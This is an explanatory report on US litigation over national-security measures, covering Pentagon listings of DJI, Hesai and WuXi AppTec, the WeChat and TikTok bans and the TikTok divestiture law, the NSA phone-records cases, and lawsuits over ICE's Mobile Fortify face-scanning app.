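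DJI also failed to show that the Pentagon lacked evidence of Chinese government support. In 2020 a state planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article reported that such centers received subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said the article did not prove that it had received any, but the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had. They also rejected DJI's complaint that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status, because accepting it would require the Pentagon to investigate every comparable company before listing one.

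DJI did win one argument. The Pentagon's report had a section explaining how DJI contributed to China's defense industry, but only the heading was visible in the public version. The district judge had relied instead on the government lawyers' arguments and material from elsewhere in the report. A court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave, so the D.C. Circuit sent this issue back to him. He can now read the classified version and decide how much of it DJI's lawyers may see.

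Even a complete victory in court would not give DJI normal access to American buyers, because the company faces separate restrictions on the US market (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

### Winning while the decision stays in force

Hesai won on constitutional grounds, but the court left its 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon corrected the process, a remedy called remand without vacatur. When deciding whether to do this, judges usually consider how serious the agency's mistake was, how likely the agency is to reach the same result properly, and how much disruption canceling the decision would cause.

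Leaving the listing in force can be sensible when a procedural mistake affects a real security measure. If the court cancels the listing, the company may sign contracts that the agency has to unwind a few months later. But if the listing stays, the company continues to be harmed by the government's mistake, and the agency has less reason to hurry. Nine days after the Hesai ruling, Judge Lin refused to leave Anthropic's designation in force on these terms.

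The D.C. Circuit relied on two earlier cases about Iranian opposition groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. In both, it had found a due process violation but kept the designation in place for foreign policy and security reasons. One of the groups, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, won in July 2010. Almost two years later the State Department still had not made a new decision, so the court gave it four months to make one. The department removed the group from the list in September 2012.

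The Pentagon listed Hesai again in June 2026, while the appeal was pending. The new listing would have kept Hesai out of Pentagon contracts even if the judges had canceled the 2024 one, and the judges mentioned this as a reason that canceling it mattered less. Annual lists thus let the Pentagon give new reasons while a court is still reviewing the old ones. The judges did not treat either company's case as moot, partly because each listing may separately damage a company's reputation.

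The ruling still lets Hesai see the unclassified evidence and answer it before the Pentagon decides again. Hesai can also use the precedent against the June listing, where the judges suspected that the Pentagon might have skipped the warning again. But the company sells mainly to carmakers, who can still read in the Federal Register that the Pentagon has listed it as a Chinese military company. The better procedure also comes two and a half years later, and it does not undo the harm Hesai described in its original complaint. According to 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ruling, the complaint said the listing had hurt Hesai's share price, lost it business and made it shelve plans to build in the United States.

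### WuXi AppTec and the misread percentage

One company on the June 2026 list, WuXi AppTec, got off it within five months. WuXi, which tests and manufactures drugs for other companies, sued three days after the listing and asked for an injunction before the end of the month. Chief Judge James Boasberg granted one on August 7, 60 days after the listing.

The Pentagon's 23-page internal report was much longer than the Xiaomi memo, but it contained an elementary mistake. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) explains that a fund run by a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer had put 5.32 percent of its money into WuXi shares, which the Pentagon mistook for owning 5.32 percent of WuXi. The fund's stake was worth about $200,000. By WuXi's calculation, a stake as large as the Pentagon claimed would have been worth about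 $850 million, over 40 times the fund's total assets.

The Pentagon also said WuXi had run studies with Chinese universities and a military hospital, but the source it cited listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The same source named the University of Michigan as the applicant for one study, a closer role than WuXi's. Boasberg observed that, by the Pentagon's reasoning, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company.

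The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list on November 10 but reserved the right to list it again on other grounds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026).

### What separated the winners from the losers

| Company | Decision | Main legal effect | First court relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | September and December 2017 | Removal to begin within 90 days; full ban October 1, 2018 | None | Lost November 30, 2018 |
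| Huawei | August 2018 | August 2019 and August 2020 | None | Lost February 18, 2020 |
| Xiaomi | January 14, 2021 | Investment ban due March 15, 2021 | March 12, 2021 | Off the list in May 2021 |
| DJI | October 2022 | Pentagon contract ban from June 30, 2026 | None | Partial win August 14, 2026; stayed listed |
| Hesai | January 31, 2024 | Pentagon contract ban from June 30, 2026 | None | Won August 18, 2026; stayed listed |
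| WuXi AppTec | June 8, 2026 | Pentagon contract ban from June 30, 2026 | August 7, 2026 | Off the list November 10, 2026 |

The two companies that lost outright were challenging laws passed by Congress. A company that challenges an agency's decision can demand the agency's file and look for mistakes in it, and Xiaomi and WuXi won this way. If Congress had named Xiaomi in a statute for the same two reasons, the judge would have had no memo to check for mistakes.

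When companies challenged an agency, the amount of evidence mattered less than whether officials had described it correctly. The Pentagon's finding about DJI's subsidies survived because the news article it relied on roughly supported the Pentagon's claim. Boasberg applied the same deferential standard in WuXi's case. Courts defer to an agency's judgment about evidence, but he found that the Pentagon had misstated what its sources said. He also noted that the government had not claimed to have classified evidence that would make up for what was missing. In DJI's case, the government did have a classified explanation, and the company has to wait while a judge reads it.

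The 60 days before Xiaomi's investment ban took effect gave Contreras time to hear both sides and rule. The delay also made it harder for the government to claim that a short pause would be dangerous, since it had already planned to wait two months. But extra time helped only a company that had a good case and asked for quick relief. Kaspersky had almost ten months between the signing of its statutory ban and the day it took effect, and lost in court four months before that day. Congress passed the Pentagon contract ban two and a half years before it began, yet the DJI and Hesai appeals ended about six and seven weeks after it began.

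Delaying a listing's legal effect also does not help if customers react to the announcement. Within ten days of the listing, WuXi's customers were asking what it meant for them, and some soon canceled projects or moved them to competitors. The government argued that they would return once WuXi was off the list. Boasberg disagreed, because a drug company that changes suppliers may have to validate the manufacturing process again and make new filings with the Food and Drug Administration, and is unlikely to repeat that work to switch back. Investors who sold Xiaomi shares in January 2021, by contrast, could easily buy them back in March.

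## The bans on WeChat and TikTok

Five months before the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, President Trump ordered bans on two Chinese apps, WeChat and TikTok. WeChat, from Tencent, combines messaging, social media and payments, and had about 19 million regular users in the United States. TikTok, a video app from ByteDance of Beijing, had more than 100 million. Courts blocked both bans before they began. Congress passed its own ban on TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that ban two days before it took effect, but the government then declined to enforce it.

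### Two orders without details

Trump signed the orders against WeChat and TikTok on August 6, 2020, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings with foreign companies. Trump argued that the apps collected personal data that the Chinese Communist Party could obtain. The orders prohibited "transactions" with the apps' owners from September 20 and gave the Commerce Department until that day to define the word.

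Tencent did not sue, but a group of WeChat users formed a nonprofit and sued in San Francisco on August 21. The government argued that the case was premature because Commerce had not yet decided what to prohibit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020). Commerce published its list of prohibitions on Friday, September 18. The list barred app stores from offering WeChat, hosting companies from supporting it and anyone from using the app to send money to or from people in the United States. The Commerce Secretary acknowledged that this would in practice shut the app down.

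The users rewrote their complaint to cover the new list. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held hearings on three consecutive days and granted a nationwide injunction on Saturday, September 19, the day before the ban was due to begin.

### Speech in one case, emergency powers in the other

Beeler based the injunction on free speech. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity for Chinese speakers. Most of her roughly 400 clients were elderly or spoke little English, and her staff counseled them and kept their records on WeChat. She had spent about a month trying to move them to other apps, but most could not manage the switch because those apps were in English. China also blocks WhatsApp and Facebook, a further problem for people with family there.

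Beeler wrote that the government had plenty of evidence about China in general but "scant little" to show that banning WeChat for everyone would reduce the danger. The government could have tried a milder measure, such as keeping the app off government devices.

She did not find that the users would probably win, and she did not have to. The Ninth Circuit still allowed a version of the sliding scale that Justice Ginsburg had defended in the Navy sonar case. Under it, "serious questions" about legality are enough if the hardship falls much more heavily on the plaintiff. This lower standard suits a judge with one day to rule, because she does not have to settle a constitutional question she has barely had time to study.

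Beeler was less receptive to the argument that the ban exceeded the president's emergency powers. The 1977 statute does not let a president regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, but she could not conclude on such an early record that cutting off technical support for an app amounted to regulating its users' messages.

Eight days later TikTok won on that argument. It had sued in Washington on September 18. The next day Commerce postponed the first part of its ban, on downloads and updates, by a week. The rest, which would have stopped American companies from hosting the app, was set for November 12. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols heard the case on Sunday, September 27, and blocked the download ban that day, hours before it was to start at 11:59 p.m.

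TikTok could rely on a second limit in the statute, which protects cross-border exchanges of "informational materials" such as films, photographs and news wire feeds. The government said it was regulating only deals between businesses. Nichols answered that the government meant to reduce the number of Americans sharing videos on TikTok to zero, which at least indirectly regulated what they shared. He found some merit in the objection that Congress could not have meant to leave a president powerless against a foreign data service. But a hostile government could also exploit news wires, which the statute protects.

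He found the harm irreparable because TikTok had been gaining 424,000 American users a day, and people who settle on another platform rarely come back. The government also did not rebut TikTok's evidence that uncertainty about its future was already driving video creators away.

### How the 2020 cases ended

Three TikTok creators had brought their own case in Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them a restraining order on September 26, partly because they had not shown irreparable harm from the November prohibitions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021). She blocked those prohibitions on October 30, 13 days before they were due to take effect. ASIL (2021), a society of international lawyers, noted that her reasoning depended on the word "indirectly", as Nichols's had.

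Nichols, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, had expected to rule on the November prohibitions before their start date. He blocked them in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) on December 7, almost four weeks after that date. The delay did not harm TikTok because Beetlestone's injunction was already in force. Nichols also held that Commerce had probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act by failing to consider milder options.

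In February 2021, the new administration asked the courts to pause the cases. In June, President Biden revoked both orders and started a broader review of foreign apps. The parties then dropped the cases as moot in July and August, according to Thompson Hine's *TikTok and WeChat National Security Cases Are Dismissed* (2021).

The users kept their apps, but no appeals court decided whether a president's emergency powers extend to a communications app, or whether a complete ban on one violates the First Amendment. A judge who hears a challenge to a similar presidential order can draw on Beeler's and Nichols's opinions but does not have to follow them.

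### A law with 270 days' notice

In August 2020, Trump had also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged that order in the D.C. Circuit, which paused the case while Biden's officials negotiated with the company. The officials eventually decided that its proposed safeguards were not enough.

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed on April 24, 2024. The act bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok unless ByteDance gives up control in a "qualified divestiture". TikTok could no longer use the argument that had won in 2020, because Congress can override limits it set in earlier laws. Like Kaspersky, TikTok had to show that the law was unconstitutional.

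Courts could fully review the TikTok law before the ban began because the law delayed the ban until January 19, 2025, 270 days after signing, and sent challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. If the case had started in a district court, the Supreme Court might have seen only an emergency request based on an incomplete record.

TikTok filed its petition on May 7, 2024, and a group of creators filed theirs a week later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Challenge to Federal TikTok Ban*. TikTok and the Justice Department agreed that they needed a decision by December 6 to leave time for Supreme Court review. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on September 16 and upheld the law on December 6, in an opinion of about 65 pages by Judge Douglas Ginsburg.

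Skipping the district court saved months, but it meant no trial judge heard witnesses or tested the evidence. Both sides relied on written statements. When they disagreed about how likely China was to take Americans' data, the judges mostly deferred to the government.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

On December 16 TikTok asked the Supreme Court to suspend the law while it appealed. Two days later the justices took up the case itself instead. They heard arguments on January 10 and ruled on January 17 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), with no dissents.

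The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The outcome then depended heavily on which of two tests they used. If a law targets speech because of its message, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. For other laws that burden speech, the government must show only that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court applied the second test because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans, regardless of what they said on the app.

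TikTok did not deny that it collected a lot of data. If a user lets the app read a phone's contacts, it can take the names, photos, job titles and notes of people who have never used TikTok. Chinese law can force ByteDance to give data to the Chinese government. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", and that the government did not have to prove that China had already obtained data this way.

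The Court also noted that the ban was conditional, since TikTok could continue under a new owner. TikTok (2024) had argued in its petition that a sale within 270 days was commercially, technically and legally impossible. The government did not contest that a sale in that time was commercially infeasible, so the justices treated the law as an effective ban, but they still upheld it. They thought the government could reasonably reject weaker measures, such as limits on data sharing, because ByteDance had reportedly refused to stop sending American data to China to train its recommendation algorithm.

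Congress also passed the law to stop China from secretly changing what Americans see on TikTok, a goal much closer to regulating speech. The Court avoided ruling on that goal by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

In 2020 the Commerce Secretary relied on a memo about TikTok that his staff finished the day before he published the list of banned transactions. By 2025 the government could cite years of negotiations and hearings, and the support of large majorities in both houses. Judge Beeler wanted specific evidence about WeChat, while the Supreme Court accepted reasonable predictions about TikTok. The better record explains part of that difference, but the Court also deferred more to Congress than Beeler had to Commerce.

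### Final review in a fortnight

The main objection to this schedule came from the justices. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that they had "a fortnight" to resolve a dispute affecting 170 million people, and called his own observations tentative. He seriously doubted the central step in the Court's reasoning, that the law was neutral about content. In its unsigned opinion, the majority also urged caution because of "the expedited time allowed", and limited the ruling to TikTok. The lawyers had nine days, including Christmas, to write their opening briefs.

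The rush probably did not change the result. Gorsuch thought the law would survive even the stricter test, and the D.C. Circuit had upheld it under that test after months of preparation. The rush is more likely to hurt the next app, because the Court left open whether a law about a platform's ownership triggers the First Amendment, and which test applies when a law has one purpose that concerns content and another that does not. The justices might have answered both questions if they had had another three months.

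They could have had those months by suspending the law, as TikTok had first asked. Trump, who was about to return to office, had also asked for a delay, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. But TikTok's case was probably too weak to justify a suspension, which would also have prolonged the data collection that Congress wanted to stop. A better division of the 270 days would have given the Supreme Court more time without suspending the law. The D.C. Circuit took 81 days to rule after its hearing, which left the Supreme Court 44 days.

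### Does a known date help?

People who favor delayed effective dates can cite TikTok as their best example. The four bans together give a more complicated picture:

| Ban | Details published | Due to begin | Decisive ruling | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat | September 18, 2020 | September 20, 2020 | September 19, 2020: blocked | 1 day |
| TikTok downloads | September 18, 2020 | September 27, 2020 | September 27, 2020: blocked | Hours |
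| TikTok hosting | September 18, 2020 | November 12, 2020 | October 30, 2020: blocked | 13 days |
| TikTok law | April 24, 2024 | January 19, 2025 | January 17, 2025: upheld | 2 days |

All four rulings came in time, and the US government had announced the dates in advance. France gave no such notice when it blocked TikTok in New Caledonia in May 2024. But knowing a ban's date is of limited use without knowing its terms. WeChat's users knew the date 45 days ahead but learned the details only two days ahead, and for most of the time between, the US government argued that they had sued too early. The hosting ban is a fairer test of whether courts can act in time, because Commerce published both the terms and the date 55 days in advance. That was enough time for a careful preliminary ruling but not a final one.

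More notice gave two courts time to decide the whole case while TikTok was still running, but it did not give anyone certainty much earlier. Courts tend to use the time they have, and the final ruling on the law with nine months' notice came two days before the ban was due to start. Until then, app stores had to prepare for a ban and creators had to decide whether to build an audience elsewhere.

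Delay is also an option only for some threats. If the government was right about TikTok, China had another 270 days to collect data on Americans. Congress evidently thought that was tolerable for a risk it had been discussing for years, but a similar delay would make little sense for software that was already leaking military secrets.

### Five orders not to enforce

TikTok shut itself down in the United States on the night of January 18 and was back within a day, before many users noticed (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). On January 20, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days and to tell companies that serving TikTok was no violation (Rozenshtein, *Trump Orders 75-Day Pause on TikTok Law Enforcement*, 2025). Apple and Google returned the app to their stores in mid-February. The law's main direct effect on users was that Americans could not download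 TikTok for less than four weeks.

Trump extended the pause four times. The law allows only one extension, of at most 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that a sale is making progress. The Justice Department claimed that the president could set the deadline aside because of his responsibility for foreign affairs. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, answered that the statute was too clear to be read that way and that the department was "vetoing it after the fact".

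The companies risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, which for 170 million users comes to $850 billion in theory. Reason reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore promised them that the government was giving up its claims, including those a later administration might bring. It is unclear whether such a promise would hold. The American Action Forum, a think tank, pointed out that the promise also gave Trump leverage over TikTok, since he could withdraw his protection if he disliked how the company moderated its videos.

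On January 22, 2026, 368 days after the deadline, TikTok's American business passed to a majority-American joint venture. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) treats this as the end of the saga. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent (Techdirt, *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, 2026), just below the 20 percent at which the law considers a company foreign-controlled.

Under the law, a sale must also end any cooperation with ByteDance over the recommendation algorithm. Critics say ByteDance still owns the algorithm, runs the shopping and marketing businesses and has a seat on the new company's board. If they are right, the deal may not be a qualified divestiture. The statute leaves that decision to the president, who negotiated the deal.

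### Who can sue over a ban that officials ignore

A company that loses its business because the government enforces a ban can always sue. If the government declines to enforce the ban, the company and the app stores have no reason to sue, so any challenge has to come from someone else who can show an injury. Lawfare argued that almost nobody could.

Suppose a nurse in Ohio has never used TikTok, but a colleague gives the app access to a contact list that includes her home address. The Supreme Court cited this kind of collection when it upheld the law. To sue, the nurse would need to show that TikTok had taken the entry, that China had it or soon would, and that a court order to the attorney general would help. She has no realistic way to find out. Congress could act on a prediction about 170 million people, but a judge would probably find the same prediction too speculative if one of them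 sued.

Competitors such as Meta have a more concrete injury, because they lose advertising to TikTok, but none of the large ones has sued. One of them, Google, has an obvious reason not to sue, because its app store carried TikTok in reliance on the government's promise.

Even a plaintiff with standing would have to overcome *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have limited staff and must choose their cases. The Court left room for an exception when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duty. Five orders suspending an entire statute look more like such a policy than a choice of which cases to pursue, but no court has said so.

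Two software engineers who own shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet, sued in the D.C. Circuit on March 5, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. They argue that the extensions and the sale were both unlawful. A former TikTok employee joined them in April, saying the deal had cost him his job and reduced the value of his stock. The government replies that shareholders cannot sue over a company's losses. It also says the plaintiffs missed the law's 90-day filing deadline, because the last decision a court could review came in September 2025. The plaintiffs count the 90 days from the completed sale in January 2026.

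The employee probably has the best claim to standing because losing a job is a concrete injury, though the government blames his employer for the loss. He would still have to show that enforcing the law would remedy that injury.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to speed up the case, and in July it left the government's objections to the judges who will decide the whole dispute. By November 16 the case had been pending for 256 days without a ruling on whether the plaintiffs could sue. TikTok's challenge to the same law took 255 days from its first petition to a final Supreme Court decision.

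## Secret surveillance: the NSA phone records and later monitoring with AI

The nurse in Ohio could not sue over TikTok because she had no way to learn whether China had her address. Americans who think their own government is watching them often have the same problem. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, collected records of Americans' phone calls under secret court orders for seven years before anyone could prove it to a judge. The public learned of the immigration agencies' face-recognition app within about two months, but the main lawsuits over it have not yet produced an order limiting its use.

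### Seven years in secret

The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk soon after September 11, 2001, on President George W. Bush's authority alone. On May 24, 2006, a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection for the first time. This court meets in secret and decides whether the government may conduct certain kinds of intelligence surveillance. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant to an authorized investigation" of terrorism. It argued that everyone's records were relevant because analysts could not find the suspicious calls without having all the records.

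The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. Analysts started from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, looked up its contacts, and could then follow the chain of contacts two steps further. If every phone had been in touch with 100 others, a search from one number would have reached about a million phones.

Some of this leaked in May 2006, when USA Today reported that phone companies were giving the NSA their customers' call records. The writer Studs Terkel and other Chicagoans sued AT&T. Judge Matthew Kennelly dismissed the case that July, two months after the surveillance court had approved the collection. The government had never confirmed the report, and he held that AT&T would reveal a state secret by saying whether it had handed over records.

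On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published one of the surveillance court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over, every day, records of all its customers' calls. The government confirmed that the order was genuine. Larry Klayman, a conservative lawyer, sued on June 6, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of that subsidiary, sued on June 11.

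### Two rulings in eleven days

Judge Richard Leon ruled for Klayman in Washington on December 16, 2013. He held that the program probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and ordered the NSA to stop collecting the plaintiffs' records and destroy those it had. But he suspended his order during the appeal because of the national-security interests. He expected the appeal to take at least six months, and it took twenty.

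On December 27, Judge William Pauley dismissed the ACLU's case in New York. He and Leon disagreed mainly about a 1979 Supreme Court decision, *Smith v. Maryland*, which held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial because they share those numbers with the phone company. Police in that case had briefly recorded the numbers one robbery suspect dialed. Leon thought the decision had little to do with collecting everyone's records for years, while Pauley thought the scale made no legal difference.

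The two judges also disagreed about whether the program worked. Pauley accepted the government's examples of plots the program had helped uncover, but Leon noted that none showed it stopping an imminent attack. In January 2014, a federal privacy board with access to classified material reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

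On May 7, 2015, the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, held that section 215 had never authorized the program. It did not decide whether the program was constitutional. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government had argued that Congress approved the program by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011, after officials had briefed some members about it. Secrecy had protected the program from lawsuits, but it weakened this argument, because Lynch held that Congress could not approve an interpretation that the public and many of its own members knew nothing about.

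Lynch's court did not order the NSA to stop, because section 215 was due to expire on June 1 and Congress was already debating a replacement. The USA Freedom Act, which President Obama signed on June 2, banned bulk collection after a 180-day transition and left the records with the phone companies. The ACLU asked for an injunction for those months, but the court refused because Congress had intended an orderly transition.

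Klayman had less success. In August 2015 the D.C. Circuit overturned Leon's injunction because Klayman was a customer of Verizon Wireless, and the leaked order named a different Verizon subsidiary. Klayman found a client who was a customer of that subsidiary, and Leon issued a second injunction on November 9. The D.C. Circuit suspended that one too. The program ended on November 29, before any injunction against it had taken effect.

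| Period | Length | What delayed the end |
|---|---|---|
| May 24, 2006, to June 5, 2013 | 7 years | Secrecy |
| June 5, 2013, to May 7, 2015 | 23 months | Litigation |
| May 7 to November 29, 2015 | Almost 7 months | Debate in Congress and the transition |

Secrecy therefore accounts for about three quarters of the time after the first court approval, and more counting from 2001. It also delayed the answer to a legal question that could be settled with almost no secret evidence. Lynch needed to know only that the government was collecting everyone's records, and then had to interpret "relevant". The surveillance court could have published its interpretation in 2006 without naming a phone company or a suspect, and Congress could have debated it nine years earlier than it did.

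The final rulings came too late to affect the program. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit also held the program unlawful, in the appeal of a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to a Somali terrorist group, but it left his conviction in place. A court could still order the stored records deleted, but it could not reverse the searches analysts had already run. Deletion also had to wait, because a judge in another lawsuit had ordered the NSA to preserve the records as evidence.

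### A court that reviews in advance

The surveillance court rules before the collection begins, so it seems to avoid the problem of slow review. Its judges, whom the Chief Justice selects from the ordinary federal courts, also see classified material that other judges rarely see. But when they approved the phone records program, only the government's lawyers appeared before them.

Fifteen judges approved the program on more than thirty occasions, but none wrote a full explanation of why section 215 allowed it until August 2013, after the leak. The phone companies could have objected to the orders, but by then none had. Their customers had the strongest reason to object but did not know the orders existed.

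When the court learned that the NSA was breaking its rules, it acted fast. In January 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been comparing each day's new records with a list of almost 18,000 numbers, only about 2,000 of which it had properly vetted. Within two months Judge Reggie Walton required the NSA to get the court's permission for each search, a restriction that lasted until September. No ordinary court ever limited the program so quickly. But the violations had gone on for almost three years, and Walton found out only because the government told him.

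Judges also usually hear only one side when police request a wiretap, but a police wiretap concerns particular suspects, and a defendant can challenge it if the case leads to a trial. The surveillance court was interpreting a statute for the whole country, with nobody to argue the other side then or later. The 2015 act requires its judges to appoint an outside lawyer in cases with a new or significant legal question, unless they find it inappropriate. It also requires the government to publish significant opinions or summaries of them. Those reforms might have revealed years earlier that the government's reading of "relevant" was weak, but they do less to help people find out whether the government holds their records.

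### Why a plaintiff cannot simply ask

The government has serious reasons for refusing to answer that question. A terrorist who learns which phone companies cooperate can switch to one that doesn't. Telling some people that they are not under surveillance also reveals something about anyone the government refuses to answer. Suppose a smuggler and nine of his neighbors each sue to find out whether the NSA has their calls. If the government tells the neighbors no but refuses to answer the smuggler, he can infer that the NSA has his calls.

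Justice Samuel Alito relied on this concern in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), which set the standard for suits over secret surveillance. In 2008 Congress gave the government new power to intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued the same day because they regularly spoke to people abroad who were likely targets. More than four and a half years later, the Supreme Court held by 5–4 that they lacked standing. Future harm had to be "certainly impending", and the plaintiffs could only guess whether the government would target their contacts, use this power to do it and succeed in intercepting their calls. Some had paid to fly abroad and meet clients in person, but the majority held that people could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen.

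Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the interception of at least some of these calls was about as likely as most future events can be. Alito replied that other people could challenge the law, such as criminal defendants whom prosecutors notified that they were using evidence from the program. But prosecutors did not start giving that notice until October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

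The state secrets privilege may still prevent a plaintiff who has evidence from using it. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, after widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department must personally claim the privilege. If the judge finds a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, the plaintiff cannot use the evidence, however badly they need it. The case can usually continue without the evidence, but the judge dismisses it if the plaintiff cannot prove a claim without the secret or the government would need the secret to defend itself.

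*Jewel v. NSA* shows how the two rules work together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued in September 2008 on behalf of Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers over the collection of phone records and internet traffic. A witness for the plaintiffs, former AT&T technician Mark Klein, described how the company copied internet traffic into a locked room in San Francisco that he linked to the NSA.

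A district judge dismissed the case in January 2010 because the alleged harm was common to almost everyone with a phone or an internet connection. The Ninth Circuit revived it almost two years later. In July 2013 a new judge, Jeffrey White, decided that a procedure in the surveillance statute allowed him to examine secret evidence privately. He eventually did, and in April 2019 he ruled for the government. He found that the public evidence did not prove that the NSA had collected these customers' data, partly because Klein could not know what happened inside the room. He also held that using the classified evidence to settle the point would endanger national security.

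The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2021. On June 13, 2022, almost 14 years after the case began, the Supreme Court declined to hear it. By then, no court had publicly decided whether the surveillance was lawful, and the phone records program had been over for six years. Earlier in 2022, the Supreme Court had held in a case about the FBI's surveillance of California mosques that the procedure White used does not override the state secrets privilege.

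### Scanning faces on the street

The plaintiffs in the current cases know much more about the technology. According to a complaint described by Law&Crime, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using an app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches for a match in government databases. These databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

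The agencies did not announce the app, Mobile Fortify. Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, points out that the public learned about it from leaked emails and documents obtained by the news site 404 Media. 404 Media published its first report in June 2025. A similar app for local police working with ICE launched that September, according to an internal document cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has sued for records about Mobile Fortify, according to its *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*.

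By January 2026, agents had allegedly used the app more than 100,000 times. Illinois and Chicago brought the largest case on January 12. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged scanning and storing faces, as well as roving patrols, warrantless arrests and the use of riot control weapons. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* called the complaint the most detailed public account so far of how the agencies had moved border technology onto city streets.

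The state and city asked the court to declare these policies unlawful and forbid them, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* shows no request for a preliminary injunction. The government asked Judge Sara Ellis to dismiss the case in March, and she heard argument on September 2. In late November she dismissed it because the plaintiffs had sued too late and not shown standing, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). They can refile until February 1.

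A state has more difficulty establishing standing than a person whose face an agent has scanned, because a state generally can't sue the federal government just to protect its residents. Illinois also weakened its case by suing four months after the enforcement campaign began and not asking for quick relief. The app was only one part of a broad complaint, so the dismissal settles little about it.

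### The women in Maine and the "little database"

Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan had the personal evidence that Illinois lacked. They were watching and filming immigration agents in Maine when, they say, agents scanned their faces and collected other data about them. An agent warned Hilton that she would end up on a "domestic terrorist watchlist" if she kept coming, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem*. Fagan filmed another agent talking about "a little database".

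They sued on February 23, 2026, and asked for a restraining order the same day. Judge John Woodcock's *Order denying TRO* (2026) lists what they wanted: no more collecting or sharing of data on them because they observed agents, no entries in a database or watchlist, and no more threats. He set an expedited schedule within four days, held a hearing on March 16 and denied the request a week later.

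Woodcock thought the case raised serious constitutional issues but that the request was too broad. According to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection*, he had no evidence that the department kept a database of protesters, that it had entered the women's information in one, or that its leaders had directed the agents' conduct. He also doubted that the harm would happen again, because ICE had disavowed the agents' behavior and was considering discipline.

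Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, had already told Congress in February that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens", according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026). The lawsuit argued that if he was right, the agents had lied to frighten people who were filming them. The threats would then be a separate violation. But the agents' photographs of the two women still exist, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a database.

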